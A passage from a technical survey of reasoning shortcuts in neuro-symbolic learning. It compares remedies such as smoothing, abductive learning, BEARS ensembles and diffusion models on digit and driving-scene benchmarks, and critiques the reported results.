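Contrastive learning trains the extractor to give the same concepts to an image and a slightly altered copy of it, and different concepts to the other images in the batch. For a handwritten 4, the copy might be shifted or tilted a little. This discourages merging in much the same way as reconstruction, but needs no decoder. Like reconstruction, it cannot rule out swapped concepts, because an extractor that consistently reads 4 as 9 and 9 as 4 satisfies the objective perfectly.

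The method depends on the choice of alterations. Turning a 6 upside down makes a 9, and cropping a street image can remove the pedestrian, so the copy no longer has the same concepts. The basic method also pushes apart the concepts of different images that show the same digit. In a batch of 64 digits, each image has about six such matches. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues note that contrastive learning has no formal guarantee of reducing shortcuts, and they list no task on which anyone has evaluated it for this purpose.

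### Smoothing

Smoothing prevents the extractor from becoming certain. *Analysis for Abductive Learning and Neural-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Yang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) defines it as requiring that, for every image, the most probable concept combination be at most $\eta$ times as probable as the least probable one.

With $\eta = 10$, an extractor fits a "stop" image best by giving each of the three hazard combinations a probability of 10/31 and "neither" 1/31. The probability of "stop" is then 30/31, or about 0.97. These probabilities are the best fit whichever hazard is in the image, so the extractor learns neither a confident shortcut nor the right hazard. On an empty road, it can give "neither" a probability of at most 10/13, or about 0.77, so smoothing also makes the labels less certain.

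The overview describes a weaker version of smoothing that only rules out complete certainty. Under this version, an extractor can give "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of one half each whenever it sees either. Either hazard requires stopping, so the extractor fits the labels perfectly even though it gives the wrong hazard half the probability. It would violate the ratio limit of Yang and colleagues, because it gives "both" and "neither" a probability of zero. The shortcuts that smoothing blocks therefore depend on which version a builder uses.

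For the ratio version, Yang and colleagues bound the expected shortcut risk, the concept loss minus the label loss:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{shortcut}}] \le \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(C - \mathrm{KC}) + \ln\eta + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln C$$

$C$ is the number of concept combinations and $\mathrm{KC}$ is the knowledge complexity. For the stop rule with equally frequent labels, $C = 4$ and $\mathrm{KC} = 2$, so $\eta = 10$ gives a bound of 3.34. Without smoothing, the risk has no upper limit. But the bound is lowest, at 1.04, when $\eta = 1$, which forces the extractor to give every combination a probability of one quarter on every image. A low risk doesn't show that the concepts are good, because the risk is a difference between two losses and can fall when the label predictions get worse.

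### How abductive learning picks its targets

Abductive learning trains the extractor on pseudo-labels. The pseudo-label for an image is the combination closest to the extractor's own prediction $f(x)$ that entails the true label:

$$\hat{c} = \arg\min_{c}\; d\big(c, f(x)\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad (c, y) \models K$$

The distance function $d$ determines the choice whenever several combinations explain the label. Counting changed concepts can leave a tie. A distance that prefers more probable combinations would break the tie, but it can choose the wrong one. Suppose that for an image of a lone pedestrian, the extractor gives a red light a probability of 0.4 and a pedestrian 0.1. This distance picks "red light" alone, which has a probability of 0.36, over "pedestrian" alone, which has 0.06. The extractor trains on that wrong target, which makes the same choice more likely next time.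 A better distance would need information that the extractor's output lacks, such as which other images this one resembles.

Yang and colleagues prove that abductive learning always has a lower shortcut risk than the usual probabilistic training. They also show that with a suitable distance function, the risk has an upper bound proportional to the function's error rate. The second result is more useful because it implies that abductive learning is nearly the same as training on concept labels if the distance function nearly always picks the true combination.

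The first result is weaker than it sounds, because the two risks subtract different losses from the concept loss. In the earlier example of a misread pedestrian, the concept loss was 3.91 and the usual risk was 3.83. The abductive risk is only 3.58 for the same extractor making the same error, because it subtracts the loss on the pseudo-label "red light only", which is −ln 0.72 ≈ 0.33.

According to the overview, Yang and colleagues also showed that the risk falls when the distance is always zero, which makes all explanations tie. If the method breaks ties at random, the extractor learns to give each of the three hazard combinations a probability of one third on "stop" images. Its concept loss and pseudo-label loss are then both ln 3, so the risk is zero even though the extractor can't distinguish a pedestrian from a red light.

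In their experiments, Yang and colleagues found that more complex knowledge lowered the shortcut risk of both kinds of training, and that the choice of distance function strongly affected abductive learning. *Curriculum Abductive Learning for Mitigating Reasoning Shortcuts* (2025) instead orders the training examples from simple to complex.

Gao and Jiang (2026), in *Explanation Selection in Abductive Learning*, study how training settles on one explanation, a complete set of concept labels for the training data. In their model, abduction weights every possible explanation by the probability the extractor gives it and trains on the weighted average. They show that this optimizes the same objective as the semantic loss. Abductive learning that relies only on the extractor's own probabilities in this way therefore has no better optimum than ordinary training.

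They also prove that training can settle permanently on one explanation, right or wrong. If any two explanations differ in at least two concept labels, training keeps the current one once the extractor's predictions have a probability above one half of satisfying all the constraints together. Changing how the optimiser scales its updates can't reverse this, as long as the steps stay within certain limits. XOR meets the condition on labels because the two ways of having exactly one concept present differ in both concepts, but the stop rule doesn't, because "red light" and "both" differ only in the pedestrian.

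In their experiments on image tasks, two common optimisers, SGD and Adam, led to different explanations of the same data. Some runs ended with wrong concepts even though only the correct explanation satisfied all the constraints. Training can therefore produce wrong concepts even on a task with no shortcuts, but some of the model's predictions then break the rules, so the builder can notice the problem.

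### Satisfying a rule by avoiding its condition

A model can also satisfy a rule of the form "if A then B" trivially, by never predicting A, and then it learns nothing about B. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this with handwritten digits in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, first presented in 2023. They removed the labels from all the 6s and instead supplied the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. Existing methods mostly satisfied the rule by no longer reading upside-down 6s as 9s.

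The gradients show why this happens. In product logic, the rule has the truth value $1 - a(1-b)$, where $a$ is the probability of A and $b$ that of B. At the start, a rotated 6 might give $a = 0.9$ but $b = 0.01$, because the network has never seen a labelled 6. A small decrease in $a$ then raises the truth value by 0.99 times the change, and a small increase in $b$ raises it by 0.9 times the change. As $a$ falls, the gradient for $b$ shrinks in proportion, while the gradient for $a$ barely changes. By the time $a$ reaches 0.1, the network gets almost no signal to learn what a 6 looks like.

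Unlike a reasoning shortcut, this failure is visible in the model's accuracy, because it gets the 6s wrong.

Li and colleagues rewrite the rule as "not A, or B" and give each part a cost, $S_1$ and $S_2$, that is zero when the part holds. The cost of the whole rule is

$$\min_{\tau_1,\tau_2}\;\tau_1 S_1 + \tau_2 S_2, \qquad \tau_1,\tau_2 \ge 0,\quad \tau_1+\tau_2 = 1$$

Training adjusts the weights $\tau$ along with the network, so they reflect how the model satisfies the rule. For conditions joined by "and", training maximises over the weights instead, which puts the most weight on the condition furthest from holding. The method also replaces the usual hand-set weight on the logical penalty with a learned variance. This variance shrinks as the model gets closer to satisfying the rule, so the remaining violations count for more.

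Li and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.8% on this task, comparable to training with all the labels. But at the minimum, the loss for an "or" is the smaller of the losses for its two parts, which the model can still bring to zero by suppressing A. The weights may keep both routes open for longer without favouring the intended one. Marconato and colleagues similarly object that the method spreads probability over everything that satisfies the rules, including unintended concepts, and so doesn't directly address reasoning shortcuts.

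### Rules and constraints in one matrix

Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, aim to prevent both failures by evaluating the rules with matrices. The network outputs a truth value between 0 and 1 for each basic statement, such as "this image shows a 6". The vector $w$ lists these values and their negations. Each row of the matrix $Q$ marks the conditions of one rule, and the matrix $D$ links rules to their conclusions. The method computes how strongly the rules support each conclusion:

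$$h = \min\big(1,\; D\,(1 - \min(1,\; Q(1-w)))\big)$$

The inner part adds up how far each condition's value falls below 1 and subtracts the total from 1. Two conditions with values of 0.9 and 0.8 fall short by 0.1 and 0.2, so the rule holds to degree 0.7. A constraint such as "never A without B" becomes a rule that concludes an extra statement $z$ whenever the constraint is violated, and training penalises any support for $z$. Constraints can therefore go in the same matrix as ordinary rules.

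For the rule about 6s, the support for $z$ is $a - b$ whenever $a$ is larger than $b$. Training then pushes $b$ up as strongly as it pushes $a$ down, and the push on $b$ doesn't weaken as $a$ falls. This may explain the method's results better than Takemura and Inoue's explanation that their encoding forces the network to output nearly true or nearly false values.

Their main test repeats the experiment with the unlabelled 6s. The table also includes DeepStochLog, a logic system based on probabilistic grammars. All figures are percentages.

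| Method | All digits right | 6s right | Rotated 6s not read as 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary network without the rule | 88.4 | 0.0 | 33.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 87.2 | 0.0 | 93.7 |
| semantic loss | 76.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| logic tensor network | 60.5 | 7.8 | 99.6 |
| Li and colleagues | 83.5 | 0.0 | 96.9 |
| DeepStochLog | 97.0 | 97.7 | 35.0 |
| matrix method | 96.7 | 92.3 | 77.7 |

The zeros next to high values in the last column are cases of trivial satisfaction. The zero for the method of Li and colleagues is hard to reconcile with the 98.8% they reported themselves. Takemura and Inoue trained every model for only five passes over 10,000 examples, which may have been too few for the weights to settle. DeepStochLog recognised the missing digit more often than the matrix method did, both here and in two of the three variants that used another digit or dataset. When the 9s were left unlabelled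 instead, DeepStochLog recognised 96.2% of them and the matrix method 65.6%.

Takemura and Inoue, who call reasoning shortcuts "cognition shortcuts", studied them on MNIST-Half by adding sums step by step. With the original four sums, the matrix method classified 41.1% of the digits correctly. Both shortcuts on this task get 0 and 1 right and 2, 3 and 4 wrong, so a model using either would score about 41.2%, the share of 0s and 1s among the images of digits 0 to 4 in MNIST's standard test set. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the correct assignment, and accuracy rose to 68.3%. It reached 99.5% after two more sums. NeurASP, which computes its gradients with an answer-set solver, also started at 41.1% but reached 97.4% after the first new sum.

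DeepProbLog scored 0.2% throughout, and the logic tensor network scored 19.1%. These models can't have fitted the training sums, because any shared digit classifier that fits 0 + 0 = 0 and 0 + 1 = 1 must read 0s and 1s correctly and so score at least 41%. The comparison therefore shows failed training or a fault in the set-up, not a difference in resistance to shortcuts. Takemura and Inoue instead describe such methods as struggling to escape shortcuts.

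As printed, the constraint for the sum 5 accepts only the reading "2 and 3", which amounts to a concept label and would exclude both shortcuts. The score of 41.1% suggests that the matrix model either trained on different rules or failed to satisfy the printed ones. Takemura and Inoue tested only simple propositional rules on digit images, and they acknowledge that results on real scenes or with first-order rules could differ.

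### Comparing the remedies

The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues compares ten strategies, including those that need labels. In the table, "yes" means that the strategy prevented all shortcuts on that task, "no" means that it didn't, and "?" means that the overview lists no test. The marks come from the journal version.

| Strategy | What it changes | Extra annotation | Count provably falls | Digit addition | Kandinsky | CLEVR | BDD-OIA |
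|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| concept labels | objective | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| editing the rules | rules | no | no | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| several tasks | rules | yes | yes | yes | ? | ? | ? |
| prototypes | objective | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| abductive learning | objective | no | no | yes | ? | ? | no |
| entropy | objective | no | no | ? | ? | ? | no |
| smoothing | objective | no | no | ? | ? | ? | ? |
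| reconstruction | objective | no | yes | yes | ? | ? | ? |
| contrastive learning | objective | no | no | ? | ? | ? | ? |
| separate reading of objects | architecture | no | yes | ? | no | ? | ? |

No strategy has a "yes" for real street scenes, and 26 of the 40 task entries are question marks. The "yes" for reconstruction on digit addition is wrong as a general claim. The overview's text describes a shortcut that reconstruction can't rule out, and in the 2023 experiment the digit scores with reconstruction were 0.1 or lower. That experiment also tested entropy on a digit-addition task, so entropy's question mark for digit addition should be a "no". The "yes" for abductive learning also needs a caveat, because the overview's text says abduction isn't guaranteed to find the true concepts.

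Combining strategies can help, but some work against each other. Marconato and colleagues point out that smoothing conflicts with both reconstruction and concept labels. Suppose smoothing leads an extractor to assign 4 and 9 a probability of one half each for an image of either digit. The decoder then lacks the information to draw the right one, which adds about ln 2, or 0.69, to the reconstruction penalty. A concept label for a 4 adds the same amount, −ln 0.5, to the concept loss. The extractor can lower either loss only by becoming more certain, which smoothing discourages.

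The best combination of objectives also depends on the predictor. On MNIST-EvenOdd with 4s and 9s labelled, Marconato and colleagues found that DeepProbLog's digit F1 was 96.2 with both reconstruction and entropy, 88.0 with entropy alone and 1.9 with reconstruction alone. For the semantic loss, reconstruction alone gave 61.5, and adding entropy lowered it to 47.2.

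## Making the model report which concepts it cannot settle

On many tasks, no practical remedy removes every shortcut. A builder can still train the model to show which concepts the labels leave undetermined, so people know which ones not to rely on. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) calls a model shortcut-aware if it meets three requirements. The model should be uncertain about the concepts that shortcuts affect and confident about the others. It should predict labels as accurately as before, and it should not need concept labels.

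### Mixing the maps that fit

Under the stop rule, 27 maps from true to predicted concepts fit the labels. One labels both hazards as red lights, and another labels both as pedestrians. An extractor that learned either map would be certain and often wrong. If a model instead gives each of these two maps a weight of one half, it predicts "red light only" and "pedestrian only" with probability 0.5 each for a lone pedestrian. Both combinations entail stopping, so the probability of "stop" is still 1. On an empty road, both maps predict "neither", so the model remains certain.

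Under the assumptions of the shortcut count, any model that predicts every label perfectly is a mixture of this kind, with weights on the fitting maps, including the intended one:

$$p(c \mid g) = \sum_{\alpha} \omega_\alpha\, \mathbf{1}\{\alpha(g) = c\}, \qquad \omega_\alpha \ge 0,\quad \sum_\alpha \omega_\alpha = 1$$

Here $g$ is the true combination, and $\omega_\alpha$ is the weight of the map $\alpha$. A model that has learned one shortcut puts all its weight on one map. The aim is to choose weights that make the predicted concepts as uncertain as possible, as measured by their entropy. With equal weights on all 27 maps, each of the three hazard combinations has probability one third in every "stop" scene, so the entropy there is ln 3, or about 1.10. On an empty road, the entropy is 0.

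*A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) also has the target of giving equal probability to all the combinations that the labels cannot separate. It lists three existing ways to reach this target: training a diverse ensemble, adding a training term that rewards equal probabilities, or using a network that can represent dependence between concepts.

### How overconfident standard models are

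Researchers measure overconfidence with the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct predictions, and average the gaps:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{\ell} \frac{|B_\ell|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_\ell) - \mathrm{conf}(B_\ell)\big|$$

If a model reads 100 digits with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 40 right, its error is 0.55.

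Marconato and colleagues tested DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and logic tensor networks on MNIST-Half. All three got more than 90% of the sums right but only about 43% of the digits. Either of the task's two shortcuts would produce that digit score if the seven ordered pairs in the data are equally common.

The calibration error was between 0.69 and 0.71 for the digits but at most 0.02 for the sums, so the model's confidence in the label cannot be used to detect a shortcut. On pairs missing from the training data, the calibration error for the sums rose above 0.9 because the models were nearly certain of sums that were nearly always wrong.

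The digit figures are hard to reconcile with the formula. A model that is right 43% of the time and always certain would have an error of 0.57, not 0.69. The comparisons between methods are therefore more informative than the absolute values.

### Training an ensemble to disagree

BEARS, short for "be aware of reasoning shortcuts", approximates the mixture with several extractors trained on the same task:

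1. The builder trains one extractor on the labels as usual.
2. The builder trains a second extractor, which earns a reward for predicting different concepts from the first while still getting the labels right.
3. Further extractors follow in the same way, each compared with all the earlier ones. Marconato and colleagues used 5 in total for the digit and Kandinsky tasks and 20 for BDD-OIA.
4. At prediction time, the ensemble averages its members' probabilities for each combination of concepts.
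5. The entropy of the average serves as the warning, as in the comparison of separately trained models.

The extractor numbered $t$ maximises

$$\log p_t(y \mid x; K) + \gamma_1\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(p_t(C \mid x)\,\Big\|\,\frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t} p_j(C \mid x)\Big) + \gamma_2\, H\big(p_t(C \mid x)\big)$$

The first term rewards correct labels, the second rewards distance from the ensemble's average, and the third rewards uncertainty within the new member itself. The weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ set the balance. (The published pseudocode adds the last two terms to a loss that training minimises, which would pull the members together. Anyone implementing it should subtract them.)

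Suppose the first member classifies every lone pedestrian as "red light only". If the second does the same, the KL term is 0. If the second predicts "pedestrian only", the term is ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for two members. Predicting "neither" would bring the same reward, but the label would be wrong and the first term would penalise it heavily. On an empty road, only "neither" gives the right label, so the loss strongly pushes the members to agree there.

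Step 4 must average whole combinations of concepts. In this example, averaging each concept separately would give a red light and a pedestrian a probability of 0.5 each. Treating them as independent would then give "neither" a probability of 0.25, which would lower the probability of "stop" from 1 to 0.75.

### Comparison with Bayesian methods

Other methods also average over several versions of a network, mostly to approximate Bayesian inference. Monte Carlo dropout randomly switches off units at prediction time. The Laplace approximation places a normal distribution around the trained weights. A probabilistic concept bottleneck model outputs a normal distribution for each concept. A deep ensemble averages several separately trained networks. The table gives concept calibration errors for DeepProbLog, averaged over five runs.

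| Method | MNIST-Half, familiar pairs | MNIST-Half, new pairs | BDD-OIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog alone | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| probabilistic bottleneck | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| deep ensemble | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| BEARS | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Dropout and the Laplace approximation produce variations of one trained network, and small changes to a network that has learned a shortcut usually leave the shortcut in place. A deep ensemble could find several shortcuts by chance, but its training does not reward disagreement about the concepts. BEARS worked similarly well with the other two predictors on MNIST-Half. With the semantic loss, though, the calibration error for new sums only fell from 0.95 to 0.75, probably because that model predicts the sum separately from the digits.

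BEARS slightly worsened DeepProbLog's calibration on familiar sums, from 0.02 to 0.09. Marconato and colleagues also report high uncertainty for every digit except 0, which they describe as the only digit unaffected by shortcuts. But, as they acknowledge in their appendix, the training sums also determine how 1 is read, so the high uncertainty about 1 was unwarranted.

The BDD-OIA result is harder to interpret. Marconato and colleagues report errors of 0.14, 0.10 and 0.02 for three groups that together contain all 21 concepts. These are too low for an average over the same concepts to be 0.58, so the paper must have computed the group figures differently. On BDD-OIA, the reward for uncertainty within each member also had ten times the weight of the reward for disagreement, so some of the improvement may come from members that are individually unsure. That uncertainty would lower the calibration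 error of any model with poor concepts, whatever the cause of its mistakes.

The extra computation is mainly in training. In a timing test on MNIST-Half, one training step for the fifth member took 6.6 times as long as a step for plain DeepProbLog. That is about four times as long as for a deep ensemble, according to Marconato and colleagues' table, although they call the two comparable. If the fifth member is the slowest and all train for equally many steps, the ensemble's total training time is up to 33 times that of one model.

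### Why independent concepts get in the way

One network could in principle express the same uncertainty as an ensemble, but most neuro-symbolic predictors can't because they assume that concepts are independent given the input. The XOR task shows why. Each of its two images shows a 0 or a 1, and the only shortcut for a shared classifier is to read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. When the true pair is (1,0), a model aware of this shortcut should therefore give (1,0) and (0,1) a probability of 0.5 each.

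In that mixture, each digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A model with independent concepts has to multiply these probabilities, which gives a different result.

| Predicted pair | Label it entails | Aware model | Independent concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | no | 0 | 0.25 |
| (0,1) | yes | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1,0) | yes | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1,1) | no | 0 | 0.25 |

Half the probability now falls on the wrong label. Training on labels removes that half by making the model certain of one pair, but the data don't determine which one. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained such a model 20 times. It learned to predict the labels in all 20 runs and learned the shortcut in 11.

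Their general theorem uses the confusion set of a true combination, which contains every combination that the fitting maps can turn it into. A model with independent concepts can represent a mixture that gives every fitting map some weight only if, in each confusion set, some concepts have fixed values and the others take every possible combination of values. This is because independent concepts give a positive probability to every combination of individually possible values. In the XOR example, each digit can be 0 or 1, so the confusion set would need all four pairs, but it contains only two.

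The stop rule fails the same test when the network reads the whole image. The confusion set of a lone pedestrian is "red light only", "pedestrian only" and "both". To give "stop" a probability of 1, an independent model must rule out "neither", so it must give at least one hazard a probability of 1. At its most uncertain, it could give a red light a probability of 1 and a pedestrian 0.5. An engineer reading the log would then see a definite red light at every stop, even where there was none.

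The exceptions are combinations that no shortcut affects and concepts that the rules do not use. If the extractor identifies red lights and pedestrians correctly, and the stop rule does not depend on green lights, an independent model can give a green light any probability without affecting the label. A second theorem covers models that must be able to represent every weighting of the maps, not just one. Independent concepts suffice if and only if each confusion set contains a single combination, or two that differ in exactly one concept. Van Krieken and colleagues do not consider rules that leave a concept free in this way meaningful in practice. That seems too dismissive, because a builder may well list concepts that only a later system will need.

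Assuming that concepts are independent can also be wrong when there are no shortcuts. If glare hides which of two lamps is lit, the red one and the green one may each have a probability of 0.5, but they are never lit together. A model that treats them as independent would give "both lit" a probability of 0.25.

### Training one network to stay uncertain

A network that can represent dependence won't necessarily stay uncertain, because ordinary training rewards an even mixture and a single shortcut equally. Van Krieken and colleagues therefore tried an objective that rewards the network for giving equal probability to every combination compatible with the label. They compared two kinds of network with the usual independent one. A joint network takes both images together as input and has a separate output for each of the four pairs. An autoregressive network predicts one digit, then the other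 given the first.

The experiments used XOR and a second task, Traffic Lights, whose label is "no" only if both digits are 1. Traffic Lights has no shortcut for a classifier that reads the digits separately. All the models in the table got more than 99% of the labels right. The figures in the table are percentages.

| Network and objective | Traffic Lights: digits right | Traffic Lights: calibration error | XOR: digits right | XOR: calibration error |
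|---|---|---|---|---|
| independent, usual | 99.9 | 0.2 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| joint, usual | 69.3 | 29.7 | 53.6 | 45.0 |
| joint, equal probabilities | 75.7 | 0.8 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| autoregressive, usual | 99.9 | 0.1 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| autoregressive, equal probabilities | 88.8 | 15.0 | 51.0 | 10.2 |

With the usual objective, the autoregressive network recognises the digits in Traffic Lights but is overconfident on XOR. An objective that rewards equal probabilities makes it much better calibrated on XOR, but it then gets 11% of the Traffic Lights digits wrong. Van Krieken and colleagues conclude that a well-designed autoregressive network can do well on both tasks, but none of the versions they report fully does.

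The likely cause is that the new objective spreads probability over every combination with the right label, including those that training could have ruled out. On Traffic Lights, it rewards the network for being uncertain about digits that the labels determine. The independent network could not use this objective, and got only 51.5% of the labels right on XOR, as expected from the table of four equal probabilities.

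Faronius and Dos Martires (2025) argued that independence is not a problem in neuro-symbolic models. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the evidence for this came from Traffic Lights, a task with no shortcuts. The results above make their reply convincing for tasks with shortcuts. On Traffic Lights, however, the independent network did as well as any other, so a builder whose task has no shortcuts gains nothing by giving up independence.

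### Revealing the concepts one by one

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models*, by van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025), keeps the convenient independence assumption but applies it in small steps. The model starts with every concept masked (hidden). The network predicts each masked concept independently, and the model reveals some of these predictions. The network then predicts the remaining concepts again, given the revealed ones.

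For the XOR pair (1,0), the network first gives each digit an equal probability of being 0 or 1. Once the model reveals a value for the first image, the network predicts the opposite value for the second with near certainty. Over many repetitions, half the results are (0,1) and half are (1,0), and all of them entail the right label. To predict a label, the model generates several combinations, applies the rules to each, and takes the most frequent answer.

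Training normally requires complete examples of the concepts to mask, and here nobody has labelled any. The model therefore generates its own candidate combination, guided by the true label, masks a random part of it, and learns from three terms. With the masking schedule used in the experiments, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\Big[-\frac{1}{t}\sum_i \log p(c_i \mid c^t, x) \;-\; \sum_j \log p(y_j \mid c^t, x; K)\Big] - H[q]$$

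where $t$ is the probability of masking each concept, $c$ is the candidate combination, $c^t$ is its masked version, and $q$ is the distribution that supplies the candidates. The first term trains the network to restore the hidden concepts, which teaches it how they depend on one another. The second trains it to predict each part $y_j$ of the label from the partly hidden concepts and the rules. The third rewards variety among the candidates, so that the model doesn't keep proposing the same explanation.

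Calculating the exact entropy takes too much computation, so van Krieken and colleagues tried two approximations. The first measures variety only among combinations that fit the label, and the second measures it among all combinations. On MNIST-Half, the first had a calibration error of 4.6% on familiar pairs, while the second had 37.9%, close to BEARS. The table uses the better version and the BEARS ensemble built on DeepProbLog. All figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs.

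| Task | Method | Familiar sums right | Familiar digits right | Calibration error, familiar pairs | New sums right | Calibration error, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-Half | DeepProbLog | 98.2 | 42.8 | 69.4 | 5.8 | 86.7 |
| MNIST-Half | BEARS | 99.2 | 43.3 | 36.8 | 6.3 | 37.9 |
| MNIST-Half | diffusion | 99.1 | 71.2 | 4.6 | 28.3 | 11.2 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | DeepProbLog | 70.8 | 0.4 | 81.0 | 7.3 | 85.4 |
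| MNIST-EvenOdd | BEARS | 92.0 | 0.5 | 28.8 | 1.6 | 26.8 |
| MNIST-EvenOdd | diffusion | 98.3 | 20.3 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 11.2 |

The diffusion model is much better calibrated on both tasks, though the paper gives the same calibration error and standard deviation for new pairs on both, so one set of figures may be a misprint. The diffusion model also read more digits correctly, but the labels fit the shortcuts just as well as the correct reading, so this improvement isn't guaranteed on other tasks. On MNIST-EvenOdd, it got almost none of the new sums right.

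On BDD-OIA, the two methods performed similarly. BEARS had a lower calibration error (16.0% against 18.9%) and a slightly higher concept F1 (19.3 against 18.5), while the diffusion model had a higher action F1 (61.7 against 60.8). The original paper reported much higher calibration errors, 0.58 for BEARS and 84% for plain DeepProbLog, compared with 16.0% and 39% here. The two papers evidently measured different things, so their calibration figures for this dataset are not comparable.

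The diffusion model needs only one network and can handle tasks too large for exact inference. On a path-planning task with a 30 × 30 grid, it found the right path 97.4% of the time, compared with 80.9% for the best earlier approximate method that predicts the same kind of concepts. Each run took between 1 and 17 hours on an older graphics card. Tuning is the larger burden, because van Krieken and colleagues found that the weights of the loss terms were critical and that the best values differed considerably between tasks. The method also needs either rules that compile into a compact circuit or a label with several parts, such as the cells of a path. Without one of these, random candidates may almost never fit the label.

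### Choosing what people should label

An annotator with time to label only a few objects can start with those whose concepts are most uncertain. Marconato and colleagues tested this on a Kandinsky task with three shapes and three colours. They first trained DeepProbLog with labels for ten red squares, which was enough for it to predict the task labels well through a shortcut. They then repeatedly chose ten more objects and supplied the shape and colour of each.

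With BEARS, labelling the objects with the highest entropy brought concept accuracy above 90% after 50 objects, or 100 concept labels. With plain DeepProbLog, choosing objects by entropy did no better than choosing at random, and accuracy levelled off at about 75% either way. An overconfident model gives nearly every object an entropy close to zero, so ranking objects by entropy provides little information. Since neither DeepProbLog method reached 90%, the experiment doesn't show exactly how many labels BEARS saved.

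It is also unclear how much of the gain came from choosing better objects. The shapes and colours form only nine pairings, and if these are equally common, 50 random objects include all nine about 97% of the time. BEARS also differed by averaging five extractors and using a different weight for the concept labels. A fairer test would have included BEARS with randomly chosen objects. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's tests on a similar task, ordinary pretraining with one labelled object per pairing reached 92%. Choosing objects by uncertainty is likely to be more useful where nobody can list the relevant cases in advance, as in street scenes.

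### When the warning is not enough

Making the model uncertain doesn't correct its concepts. Suppose the ambulance, which in an emergency should stop only for people, uses the even mixture of the two extractors that merge the hazards. For a lone pedestrian, the model gives "stop" a probability of 0.5. This is better than the original shortcut, which confidently predicted "go", because a safety system could react to the doubt. But the model gives the same 0.5 for a lone red light. In the earlier sample of 100 street images, it would be unsure in 45, and only 5 of those show a pedestrian. An ambulance that braked whenever it was unsure would stop at every red light, which the emergency rule was supposed to prevent.

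An ensemble can also fail to warn of a shortcut, because its members may all agree on it. Marconato and colleagues found that this tended to happen when the rewards for diversity were too weak, and that overly strong rewards could make the members worse at predicting labels. On BDD-OIA, 20 members can represent very few of the roughly $10^{903}$ maps that fit. Two members that disagree are enough to flag a concept, but agreement among all 20 is weak evidence that the concept is right.

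Even when the members disagree, the correct reading may not be among their answers. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the training sums allow six readings of the even digits. If five members each learned one of the six at random, there would be about a 40% chance that none had learned the correct one. Picking the most popular answer would then always give a wrong reading.

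## Shortcuts when the rules are learned or the task is not classification

The remedies and warnings so far assume that someone has written down the rules. For many tasks nobody has, so the model must learn them too. The best-known design for this is the concept bottleneck model. A neural network predicts the concepts, and a simpler layer, usually linear, learns how much each concept counts towards each label. A person can read that layer's weights to see which concepts led to a decision. Some developers train the concepts on annotations, but others skip these because of the cost. Without annotations, the labels alone have to determine both the concepts and the rules.

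When a wrong concept leads to a wrong label, training with fixed rules corrects the concept, but training that also learns the rules can correct the label by changing the rule and leave the concept wrong.

### Two mistakes that cancel

Suppose each image shows two digits, each 0 or 1, and the label is "yes" if exactly one is a 1 (XOR). An extractor that inverts only the first digit would get every label wrong under this rule. But if the model also learns the opposite rule, "yes if the two concepts are equal", every label is right. The table compares this model with one whose extractor computes the label and stores it in the second concept.

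| True digits | Label | First digit inverted, rule "yes if equal" | Label stored in second concept, rule "copy the second concept" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | no | 1, 0 → no | 0, 0 → no |
| 0, 1 | yes | 1, 1 → yes | 0, 1 → yes |
| 1, 0 | yes | 0, 0 → yes | 1, 1 → yes |
| 1, 1 | no | 0, 1 → no | 1, 0 → no |

The inverted digit is harmless. Without concept labels, the model's outputs have no names until someone compares them with annotated images, and that person would name the first output "the digit is 0", which makes the learned rule correct. Renaming cannot fix the other model, because its second concept depends on both digits. Its rule is also useless as an explanation, since the extractor has already computed the answer.

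Bortolotti and colleagues make this distinction precise. Let $\alpha$ be the map from true to predicted concepts, $\beta$ the learned rule and $\beta^*$ the true one. A model has the intended meanings if

$$\alpha(g) = \psi(P g), \qquad \beta(c) = \beta^*\big(P^{-1}\psi^{-1}(c)\big)$$

where $P$ reorders the concepts and $\psi$ renames the values of each concept separately. The learned rule must undo both changes before applying the true rule. Any other model that fits the labels as well as possible is a joint reasoning shortcut. Its concepts may be wrong, or its rule, or both.

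A learned rule can be wrong even when all the concepts are right. Suppose the car ahead has its brake lights on in every training image with a red traffic light, and in no others. With labels for both concepts, the extractor can learn to detect each correctly, but the learned rule may be to stop for brake lights and ignore red traffic lights.

### How many more shortcuts there are

To count joint shortcuts, Bortolotti and colleagues count all pairs of a map and a rule that fit the training labels, then subtract the harmless relabellings:

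$$N_{\text{joint}} = \sum_{(\alpha,\beta)} \mathbf{1}\{\beta(\alpha(g)) = \beta^*(g)\ \text{for all}\ g \in \mathrm{supp}(G)\} \;-\; \prod_{\xi} m_\xi! \prod_{i} n_i!$$

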